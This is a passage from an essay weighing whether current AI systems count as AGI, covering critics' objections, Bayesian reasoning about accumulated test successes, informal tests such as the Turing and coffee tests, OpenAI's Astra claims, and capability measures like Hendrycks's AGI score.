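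Language models also need far more examples than children do to learn a concept. Chen and colleagues compare this to chess, where a master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one. The comparison works if general intelligence means what a system can do now, but not under Pennachin and Goertzel's definition, which includes learning new types of problem. A system that needs a huge number of examples will be poor at any problem for which few exist.

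The best-known objection is that language models only recombine patterns from their training data, and so must fail on truly new problems. According to Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026), the comment answers that models have solved unpublished mathematical problems. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), philosophers discussing the comment disagreed about what this proves. One thought that models can only fill gaps between things they have already seen, but added that most human work, including science, is like that too. Another pointed out that nobody can say precisely what counts as a gap when the training data includes a large part of the internet.

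### What the critics dispute

Few critics deny the medals or the exam results. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus do dispute some of the broader facts, saying that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up and check their work. The point about long tasks has weakened, since METR later found that Claude Mythos Preview could do about half of the tasks that take people 16 hours. The paper also mentions an economic forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. But Cowen had predicted that people would take a long time to learn to use AGI properly, so a slow start for the economy is roughly what either side would expect.

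Much of the disagreement is about how to define AGI. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors say that it originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that Chen's group has replaced this with good test results. The older definitions do emphasise novelty, but they don't specify how well a system must perform to qualify.

Chen and colleagues also use two slightly different standards. They begin with a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", then ask only for sufficient breadth and depth. A system could meet the second standard but not the first if it were good at mathematics, law and poetry but failed many ordinary tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026) goes further and argues that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

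Other critics accept the test results but deny that they show general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings. This is a good reason to distrust a test that records only the verdicts. The difference still showed up in behaviour once researchers looked at the right cases, though, so it supports testing more widely rather than abandoning behavioural tests.

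The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, thinks we should consider where the behaviour came from. He can usually recognise fruit in a grocery store at a glance, but if he knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, he would look more carefully. Similarly, a good answer from an unaided person is better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a machine built to produce good answers. This is a strong reply to premise 6. We credit people with general intelligence on weak evidence because we already know a lot about people.

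Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, goes further and calls it circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests. That is too strong, because schools teach pupils what exams will cover, and an exam with new questions still shows what they have learned. But training on a test does make familiar questions much less informative.

Vannacci (2026) argues in a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, that we don't need intelligence to explain a language model's behaviour, since we already know that it works by predicting the next piece of text. He would accept AGI only on evidence that this mechanism can't fully account for what a system does. No computer program could meet that standard, because a program's mechanism always accounts for its output. Knowing that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it gets a difficult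 proof right. Bergen, one of the people Vannacci is answering, says that researchers still have no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026) gives the most thorough rejection in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are defined as those that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because an imitation could meet it, just as pyrite would meet a definition of gold as a yellow metal. In his view, real intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

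Feser then compares AI to stage magic. However good their tricks are, we know Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic because we know what kinds of methods they use. He argues that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meanings, so better answers only make the imitation more convincing. He considers this a conceptual point and denies that the two sides are offering rival explanations of the same evidence.

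If Feser is right, no number of correct answers can show that a computer is intelligent, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability that starts at zero. But his comparison of computers to stage magicians works only if the two are alike, which the other side denies. One of Feser's readers asked how people learn meanings, given that a child also has only physical sights and sounds to learn from. Another asked whether there was any task that computers could never do because they lack intelligence. If there isn't, Feser and Chen could agree about everything a machine will ever do and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

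### When correct answers accumulate

For everyone else, the value of a long list of successes depends on how much each one adds to the others. If the questions are independent, Bayes' rule allows the user to multiply their likelihood ratios:

odds after ten answers = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₁₀

"Independent" here means that, once we know whether the system is general, its result on one question doesn't help us predict its result on another.

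Ten easy questions can be better evidence of general intelligence than the single hard question, which raised an estimate of 10% to 67%. If each is as easy as the first question about the actor, 90% of general systems and 60% of other systems answer it correctly, so each correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten independent correct answers have a combined ratio of 1.5^10, or about 58, which raises the same 10% estimate to about 86%.

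Now suppose that all ten questions ask for actors' names, and that a system with this skill gets them all right while one without it gets them all wrong. If 90% of general systems and 60% of the others have the skill, the first correct answer has a ratio of 1.5 and the other nine add no evidence, so the estimate rises only to 14%.

| Results | Combined likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting at 10% |
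|---|---|---|
| Ten right, each using a separate skill | 58 | 86% |
| Ten right, using three skills between them | 3.4 | 27% |
| Ten right, all using one skill | 1.5 | 14% |
| Ten right and three wrong, each using a separate skill | 0.9 | 9% |

The last row shows the effect of leaving out the failures. A wrong answer to one of these questions has a likelihood ratio of ¼, so three of them more than cancel the ten correct answers. Someone who saw only the successes would put the probability at 86%, when the full record justifies 9%. The calculation therefore also has to include o3's failures on the simple questions that Cowen says trick it.

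Real questions usually overlap without being exact repeats. Survey researchers have a formula for this, the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models. If a group has n questions and their results have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth roughly this many independent questions:

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent questions, and with a correlation of 0.1 they count as about 5.3. The formula describes how precisely a group of questions measures an average score, so it is only a rough guide to how much the answers should change a belief. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which perfectly correlated questions count as a single observation.

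One enthusiast's questions are likely to overlap because they reflect that person's interests. Cowen also judges all ten answers himself, so if he is too easily impressed by fluent essays, he will overrate every answer, and asking a hundred more questions wouldn't correct the mistake. Ten questions from ten people in different fields, each judging the answer to their own question, would be much better evidence.

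A system without general ability can answer questions from ten different fields well if its developer trained it on every subject people often ask about. Suppose one in ten systems without general ability has had such training and does as well on familiar questions as a general system would. The combined likelihood ratio then can't exceed 10, however many familiar questions the user asks, and a 10% initial estimate that the system is general can't rise above about 53%. To raise the estimate further, the user needs tasks that a general system would do better than a system with this training, such as playing a game with newly invented rules.

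A long list of high benchmark scores also contains less information than its length suggests, because the scores are closely correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 well-known benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the equivalent figure for a group of leading models was 79%.

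How much less depends on why the scores go together, which the correlations alone can't settle. If the cause is general ability, each score is separate evidence of it, but if the cause is broader training, the scores partly repeat the same evidence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the single factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 but only 64% among four later ones. Four models are far too few to show a trend. If larger samples confirm the drop, success on one benchmark will predict less about the others, so each additional success will be more informative.

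### More than a collection of anecdotes

People who deny that AGI has arrived sometimes call the case for it anecdotal. That criticism is fair to Cowen's posts but much less fair to the Nature comment. Olympiad problems are new, and human contestants attempt them too. The 73% result came from a study that included human participants for comparison. A leaked question or a lucky guess might explain any one of these successes, but is a very poor explanation for so many in such different fields.

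The accumulated evidence shows that the best language models aren't narrow the way AlphaGo or a calculator is. An earlier Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compares them to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards but could run many different kinds of program. If "general" means only that, the argument succeeds. It is much less convincing if AGI has to do nearly everything a competent adult can do, because a list of successes leaves out the tasks on which the models fail. Hendrycks and colleagues counted failures as well in their battery of tests, and GPT-5 scored only 57%.

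The list also combines the achievements of different systems. GPT-4.5 did well in the conversation study, while other models reached gold-medal level in mathematics. Together, these results show what the technology can do, but a claim that one system is generally intelligent needs evidence about that system.

Many impressive answers would be stronger evidence of general intelligence if one unchanged system did well on tasks that sceptics had chosen in advance from many fields, and testers reported every failure. Learning unfamiliar tasks from a few examples would add more than another exam result, since broad training is less likely to explain it. The evidence would be weaker if success often disappeared when testers slightly changed a familiar problem, or if a system gave the right answer without the information it needed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical models that stayed accurate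 when key inputs were missing, which suggests some of their correct answers didn't come from understanding the case.

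## Informal tests for AGI and the objections to them

Several people have named one task that would convince them a machine has general intelligence. In *What is AGI?*, Muehlhauser (2013) considered four such tests: holding a typed conversation, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, earning a degree and doing a job. In early 2026 Hassabis and Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, each proposed another. These proposals improve on a question a user happens to ask because the proposer commits to the task before seeing the result. But most still rely on one task to represent all the others.

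### The Turing test

Turing began with a game for three people. A judge exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. Temtsin and colleagues take him to mean that the machine passes if judges guess wrong at least as often as they do when a man plays.

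A different, widely known pass mark comes from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was separate from the test's criterion. Organisers of a 2014 event still used it to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so the judges may have excused its clumsy replies.

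The test assumes that a machine needs general intelligence to converse like a person, an assumption Dennett defended. The best-known recent evidence, including the 73% figure for GPT-4.5, comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Jones and Bergen ran two randomised, preregistered experiments, one with undergraduates and one with people recruited online. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which one was human. Judges who couldn't tell the difference would choose the machine about half the time.

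There were 1,023 of these games, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds GPT‑4.5 Can Be Mistaken for a Human* (2026). Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and about 36% of the time without those instructions.

In a follow-up, 205 people played 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5. The table also includes the 37 games that Temtsin and colleagues ran without a time limit, in which judges took a median of 12 minutes.

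| System | Time limit | Judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 5 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5, playing a character | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 15 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, playing a student | none | 3% |

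ELIZA, a simple keyword program, did about as well on the short Turing test as GPT-4o, which knows far more. A few lines of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without teaching it anything about the world. Both results suggest that the test mostly measures how well a system imitates a person's manner.

The judges' explanations support this. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4, 35% of the judges' reasons concerned linguistic style and 27% concerned social and emotional traits (Jones and Bergen, 2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*). So a system with little general ability might pass by being good at small talk, and a very capable one might fail because it writes like an assistant or knows too much.

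The format also affects what counts as a pass. In that earlier experiment, each judge talked to only one partner, either a person or a machine. Judges accepted GPT-4 as human 49.7% of the time, which falls short of a pass because they accepted real people more often, though still only 66% of the time. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* argues that single-partner versions are weaker than Turing's because the judge has no person to compare the machine with.

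### Whether expert judges would change the result

Some people don't accept the 73% result as a pass. A forum post with the same title as the paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, argues against declaring a pass until a system succeeds under stricter conditions. The usual suggestion is to let experts ask whatever they like for as long as they like.

Some evidence suggests that expertise would help judges. In the experiment with GPT-4, judges who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were better at spotting the machine. The judges who caught GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games weren't even experts, since Temtsin and colleagues had excluded people from computer science and philosophy.

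The researchers suspect that short time limits explain why other studies found that machines passed. Their data don't show this clearly, because judges who took longer were no more accurate. In the table, Llama 3.1 also did equally well in 5 minutes and in 15. The choice of model and its instructions may matter more. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and its instructions told it to answer in formal language even though it was supposed to pass for a student.

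Temtsin and colleagues were also the only ones to run Turing's original game for comparison. Judges were wrong in 21 of 37 games (57%) when a man imitated a woman, so GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed with 3%. GPT-4.5's 73% would be a pass if the comparison figure were similar in the study that tested it.

Expert judges would probably lower that 73%, but they would also make the test harder than Turing intended, since he said in 1952 that the judges shouldn't be experts on machines. An expert might identify the machine with a trick that has little to do with intelligence, such as making a request that chatbots are trained to refuse. As of late 2026, language models can pass short Turing tests with ordinary judges. It isn't known how the best current models would do in a long interrogation by experts.

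### The coffee test

As described in Scientific American, the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The machine must find the kitchen, work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker and look for the filters without breaking anything. The proposal doesn't specify how many homes the machine must visit, how long it has, or whether it may ask the owner where the coffee is.

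The coffee test depends on the assumption that only a generally intelligent machine could cope with so many different kitchens. But a company could train a robot on thousands of kitchens and teach it only to make coffee. Similarly, self-driving cars can handle unfamiliar streets but can't do much besides drive. A generally intelligent system could also fail the test because it had no body or had clumsy hands.

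Robots were still poor at similar chores in November 2026. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports on an experiment in which nine language models each controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The company Artificial Analysis gave each model five practice runs per task, then changed the room layouts and the lighting. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of them broke it at least once.

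Most of the trouble was with grasping, which may have more to do with the robot's controls than with the model's intelligence. In another experiment, OpenAI's Astra used real robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. The same model succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with an improved version, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A robot may therefore spill the coffee because its control software is bad, even if its model is capable.

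### The robot student

Goertzel proposed that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as human students do, and earn a degree. This would test much more than an exam does, because the robot would have to learn new material over several years, take part in discussions, and perhaps work with other students in a laboratory.

Goertzel assumed that nobody can earn a degree without a wide range of abilities, but whether that is true depends on the degree. Language models already write good essays and do well in written exams, so a robot might pass a course assessed that way and still be unable to do simple things that universities never test.

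Failing to earn a degree would show very little, because most adults don't have one. No robot is known to have earned a degree in this way. Even excellent exam results from a language model don't meet Goertzel's condition, because the model hasn't learned the subject by taking the course.

### The employment test

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested measuring machines by the percentage of all human jobs they could perform successfully (McPherson, 2021, *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*). Nilsson called his goal human-level machine intelligence, which let him avoid defining general intelligence.

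The percentage of jobs that AI can do could be high without any general system, because a thousand narrow programs that each do one job would score as well as one program that could do all thousand. A generally intelligent system might also score badly, because many jobs require hands or must legally be done by a human. And no person could do more than a small fraction of the world's jobs without retraining.

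OpenAI's charter defines AGI similarly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one that requires automating a multi-step process. These scores come from samples of tasks and can't be read as percentages of jobs. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) adds that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work, so it remains unclear whether Astra meets the company's definition.

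Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, argues that people want AI systems that can do whole jobs but test them on narrow tasks. He suggests grading each task by how much the system has to decide for itself. At the lowest level, the tester specifies the problem and what the solution should include. At the highest, the tester only names a general area, and the system has to find the problems as well as solve them.

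Running a shop is close to the highest level. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a small San Francisco shop run by an AI system lost $62,000 in its first four months. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave too readily. A test made of short office tasks would probably miss these mistakes of judgement, which built up over months. One shop proves little, though, and plenty of people also lose money when they open one.

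### Ng's Turing-AGI test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposed a test meant to be closer to what the public expects of AGI. The machine is given a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom, as if it were a remote employee. A judge then designs a work assignment that lasts several days, such as training as a call-centre operator, then taking calls and receiving feedback on them. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person would.

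Nobody tells the machine or its developers in advance what the job will be. Ng thinks this is a major advantage over ordinary benchmarks, because developers tend to tune their models to published tests, at least indirectly. The training period is also good because it shows whether the system can learn something new and respond to correction.

Ng criticises fixed benchmarks for measuring only "one narrow sliver of intelligence", but a test that uses one call-centre job has the same flaw. Companies already build AI systems for customer service, and one of them might pass if the judge happened to choose that job. A fairer version would have several judges who each chose a different kind of work. Ng suggests holding a competition, but he doesn't specify how many judges or jobs it should include, or how to decide whether the machine did "as well as" the person.

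The standard is also high. Most generally intelligent adults would do worse than a skilled professional after a few days of training, so a machine could fail the test and still be as capable as most people.

No system is known to have passed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. The result is relevant, but it doesn't show whether Astra could learn an unfamiliar job and do it properly for a week.

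### The Einstein test

Hassabis proposed the hardest test at a summit in India in February 2026. He would train a system with a knowledge cut-off of 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he would call the system AGI, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026).

The cut-off is meant to ensure that the system can't simply repeat the theory. Hawkins recommends the same precaution for testing research ability in general. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which he chose because it solved an open problem by combining existing ideas and needed no experiments. All the training data, including any used for fine-tuning, would have to predate the paper. For the Einstein test, a single modern physics textbook in the training data could invalidate the result.

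The testers could also accidentally give the answer away. If they ask the system for a new theory of gravity, they reveal that the existing one needs replacing, and suggesting that it think about curved space would give it much of the solution. Einstein had also taken some important steps towards general relativity by 1911, so the system would start partway through his work.

Success would be extraordinary, but the system might still be useless at most things other than theoretical physics. Hardly any physicist of the time could have done what Einstein did, so failure would be almost no evidence against general intelligence. The system might also fail for lack of training data, since far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train models today. No system is known to have passed this test either.

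### What one pass or fail leaves out

McPherson compared single-task tests with batteries of tasks like the ones psychologists use, and judged the batteries better on every criterion he considered. His main objection to single-task tests is that general intelligence includes adapting to situations nobody foresaw, which success at one known task can't show. AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test.

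McPherson also objects that a pass or a fail doesn't measure degrees of success. Suppose one robot makes the coffee but forgets the filter, and another never finds the kitchen. Both fail, so the result doesn't show which is better or how close either came, and it gives developers very little help in improving their systems. The objection applies less to Nilsson's measure, which is already a percentage, and to the Turing test, where researchers can report how often a machine fools the judges.

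His remaining, more practical objections are that the tests lack precise rules, need people to judge the results, and take a lot of time and money to run. Ng's test would need a judge to design several days of work and a skilled person to do the same work for comparison.

The most serious problem may be that whoever proposes a test assumes its task requires general intelligence. McPherson warns that this assumption could prove wrong as people learn more about the task, which is what happened with chess.

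A machine can beat the best human chess players without general intelligence, even though people need broad abilities to play well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't do anything except play chess. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote widely read books about the mind, had predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent and not just a chess player. This was a natural prediction, because good human players have to plan ahead, weigh up positions and guess what their opponents will do.

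Hawkins thinks this is a general pattern. In his view, researchers have too often invented tasks from their intuitions about intelligence, and those tasks have a poor record. He would rather test whether systems are competent at real work. That seems sensible, though choosing which work to include also relies on intuition.

Batteries of tasks can have this problem too. One of the two batteries that McPherson recommended in 2021 consisted of olympiad mathematics problems for primary-school children. Models have since reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and people still disagree about whether they are generally intelligent. But if one task in a varied battery turns out to be easier for machines than expected, the testers can replace it and keep the rest, which isn't possible with a single-task test.

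### The claims about Astra

These tests received new attention in September 2026. On 3 September Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, ended a press briefing about Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying people may look back and conclude that AGI was created around then, perhaps with this model.

Brockman was less definite when reporters questioned him. According to Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans*, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, although he thought it did. OpenAI's launch page didn't claim that Astra was AGI. Goldstuck thought a better demonstration would have been to let Astra give the briefing and answer the reporters' questions itself. That would have been another informal test, and not a very hard one, because a company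 can rehearse its own product launch.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition and no further evidence. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so he has a financial interest in people believing him.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with the tests researchers had proposed. Its comparison, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), covers the Turing, coffee, robot student and employment tests, along with more recent benchmarks. The society found the evidence for Astra uneven. Independent testers had measured how well Astra learns unfamiliar games, and OpenAI had reported scores in areas such as mathematics and computer use, but nobody had tested it directly on some of the other abilities that the proposed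 tests require.

For two of the older tests, the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the society lists only "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier OpenAI models, not a pass by Astra. The Lovelace Test requires a system to produce something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. The society also states that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so even passing every test wouldn't have settled whether Astra is an AGI.

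People can credit an impressive result to the wrong system. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. The society's entries for earlier GPT models call for the same caution, because Turing test results vary greatly with the model and its instructions.

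### Who moves the goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse critics of moving the goalposts, which means replacing a test with a harder one once a machine passes it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes this charge against Marcus. Marcus had helped Hendrycks and colleagues write their definition of AGI, which compares a machine with a well-educated adult, but when he answered Huang, he referred to the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

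Some of those tasks are far beyond most adults. A reader of Marcus and Brundage complained that three of them required work good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Marcus and Brundage had said that completing at least eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. If the reader is right, a system with ordinary human abilities could complete seven at most, too few to meet that threshold.

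In Marcus's defence, he published the tasks well before Astra existed, so he didn't invent them to exclude it. He also gave the model some credit, calling it "pretty impressive" and noting reports that it was a genuine advance (quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*). But he used one standard in a paper and a harder one in an argument, which makes it difficult to know what would satisfy him.

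Some critics may never accept that a machine is intelligent. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* predicts that machines will keep making mistakes and that people will keep citing them as proof that the machines aren't intelligent. People make mistakes too, so a critic who argues this way should be able to say how many would be acceptable.

People who claim AGI has arrived also change the standard, usually by lowering it. Ng complains that companies promising AGI within months tend to justify the claim by choosing a much lower standard than the public has in mind. The standard has also dropped over a longer period. Science News reports that AGI originally included physical tasks such as fixing a car, and that most of the field turned to narrower definitions when robotics fell behind. Leaving out physical tasks may be justified, but it makes it easier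 for a chatbot to qualify as AGI.

It can be fair to drop a test after a system passes it, because the pass may show that the test measured less than people supposed. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* compares a bad test of intelligence to measuring happiness by how many times a day a person smiles. Someone using that measure would be right to abandon it after meeting a miserable person whose job requires smiling.

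A fair critic of a test should be able to name something the test was supposed to predict and show that the machine can't do it. This was easy with chess, since Deep Blue could do nothing else. The five-minute Turing test is open to the same criticism, because ELIZA scored as well as GPT-4o on it. If a robot someday makes coffee in fifty strangers' homes, it won't be enough to say that it has only learned about kitchens. The critic should choose another household job that a person who can make coffee could also do, and test the robot on it.

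### What informal tests do well

Informal tests are easy to understand. Anyone can picture a robot searching a stranger's cupboards for coffee filters and judge whether it succeeded, even without knowing what a benchmark is. A score of 59.3% on a set of office tasks means much less to most people, though it may be better evidence. Informal tests are easy to apply to bold claims too, so when an executive announces that AGI has arrived, a listener can reasonably ask whether the system could learn a new job within a few days.

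Some of these tests are also hard to prepare for. Developers can't train a system for a specific job that Ng's judge hasn't thought of yet, or on images of a kitchen that nobody has photographed. This advantage lasts only while the range of possible tasks stays wide. If every judge chose call-centre work, developers would soon train for it.

The tests also show what people expect AGI to do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Hardly anyone would accept that list as a scientific test, but it includes physical work and dealing with other people, which are easy to leave out of an exam on a computer. Ng's test adds learning on the job, and Hassabis's adds discovering something new. If a more formal test leaves out these abilities, many people will feel that a machine that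 passes it still isn't what they meant by general intelligence.

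## Existing measures of general capability

Most of the informal tests use one task to represent all the others. Researchers have also built measures that cover many abilities or many unfamiliar problems and give a score instead of a pass or fail. Three of these come up often in arguments about AGI: the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, a framework from Google DeepMind, and a set of games called ARC-AGI-3. They measure quite different things, and they also differ in how much help a system may get from the software around it.

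### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten abilities on their list 10 points and divide those points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for working out a hidden rule from examples, 2 for understanding what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. A system's AGI score is the total number of points it earns, expressed as a percentage.

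| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
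| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Say which flat shape can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks a system must be able to do and give sample questions only as illustrations, so answering those correctly isn't enough. They leave testers to choose the best questions available, which makes the test harder to prepare for than a published list of questions. They also advise testers to rephrase questions, or ask similar new ones, in case a developer has trained on the originals.

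People award the points by hand, so two careful testers could give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and suggest that readers judge for themselves whether a grader has been reasonable. The published scores have no margin of error, so nobody knows how much two graders' totals would differ.

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. The memory tasks are things like summarising the end of a novel draft the user shared yesterday, or formatting a balance sheet the way the user explained earlier in the week. A person does this without effort, but a language model normally learns nothing permanent from a conversation. The software around it can make it look as if it has learned, for example by keeping the whole conversation in the prompt.

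Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds of this kind "capability contortions", because a system uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. Long prompts use working memory in place of long-term memory. Web search makes up for a model's unreliable recall of facts and hides its lack of a lasting record of its own experience. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for these workarounds, so testers must turn off outside tools for the memory tasks. In their view, long prompts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and stop working when a task depends on weeks of accumulated detail. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a component that keeps adjusting the model as it learns.

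If the graders had accepted notes and web search as a full substitute for memory, GPT-5 could have gained up to 10 points for storing memories and 4 for avoiding invented facts, raising its total to as much as 71%. The rule may therefore account for about a third of the gap between GPT-5's score and 100%.

### Whether every AGI would score 100%

The rule is hard to apply consistently. A model that reasons in writing before it answers also uses a strength (producing text) to make up for a weakness (solving a problem in one step). Yet the testers ran GPT-5 in a mode that lets it reason in writing when it needs to, and counted the results. Written reasoning also takes a lot of computation, so computation can't be what separates it from the workarounds the rule excludes.

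A better defence of the rule is the prediction that systems relying on notes and search will fail once a task goes on long enough. Testers could check this by correcting a system's work every day for a month, then seeing whether it still follows the first day's corrections. If a system with good notes did as well as a person, a score of zero would be hard to justify.

It is also unclear whether a score of 100% means that anything achieving it is an AGI or that every AGI would achieve it. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%, which commits them to both claims, but the second is much harder to believe. A blind historian is generally intelligent, but she would lose all 10 points for vision and another 4 for visual working memory, so she couldn't score above 86%. A machine could also be generally intelligent and score below 100%. Suppose an AI consists of four programs that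 are each fairly stupid alone but together think as well as a person. A tester who treats three of them as outside tools and switches them off will correctly conclude that the fourth isn't an AGI, but won't have tested the whole system.

Flawed questions matter more with such a strict standard. One bad question has little effect on a score of 57%, but it could keep a system from reaching 100%. One of the sample questions asks which letter is most likely missing from "do_r". "Door" is the obvious answer, but "doer" and "dour" are words too. Another asks who the president of the United States is. Whether a model without web search answers correctly depends partly on when its developer stopped training it.

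People might not reach 100% either. Hendrycks and colleagues say the full score represents somebody "highly proficient" who has mastered everything in the test, which is a higher standard than a college degree. They don't report scores for any people, so we don't know whether the typical graduate would get 95% or 75%, which makes 57% hard to interpret.

The other claim, that whatever scores 100% is an AGI, is more plausible but not certain. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) warn that psychologists' tests assume the test-taker isn't just a collection of programs for answering test questions. That is a safe assumption about people, but a machine might be such a collection and get a respectable IQ score while being almost useless at anything else. The AGI score covers far more than an IQ test does, which makes such a collection harder to build, but developers now have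 the list of abilities and a reason to work through it.

Both published scores are for models released by August 2025, so they don't show how systems from late 2026 would do. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system with no long-term memory could score 90%. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

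### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori, Shane Legg and colleagues, proposes measuring a system on ten mental faculties and comparing it with people on each one, without combining the results into a total score. It argues that earlier measures, including the AGI score, don't cover the whole of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

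Eight of the faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a first impulse

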